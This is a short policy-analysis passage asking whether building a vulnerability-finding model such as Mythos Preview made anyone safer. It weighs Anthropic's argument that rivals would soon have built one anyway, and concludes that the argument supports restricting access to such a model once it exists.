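The hardest question is what would have happened if nobody had built a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Defenders and most attackers would both have missed many flaws. Anthropic argues that other companies would soon have built one anyway, and Kimi's rapid improvement gives that some support. If so, letting defenders use such a model first was valuable. This supports limiting access to a dangerous model once it exists, but it does not show that building the model left anyone safer than if every company had stopped at weaker ones.
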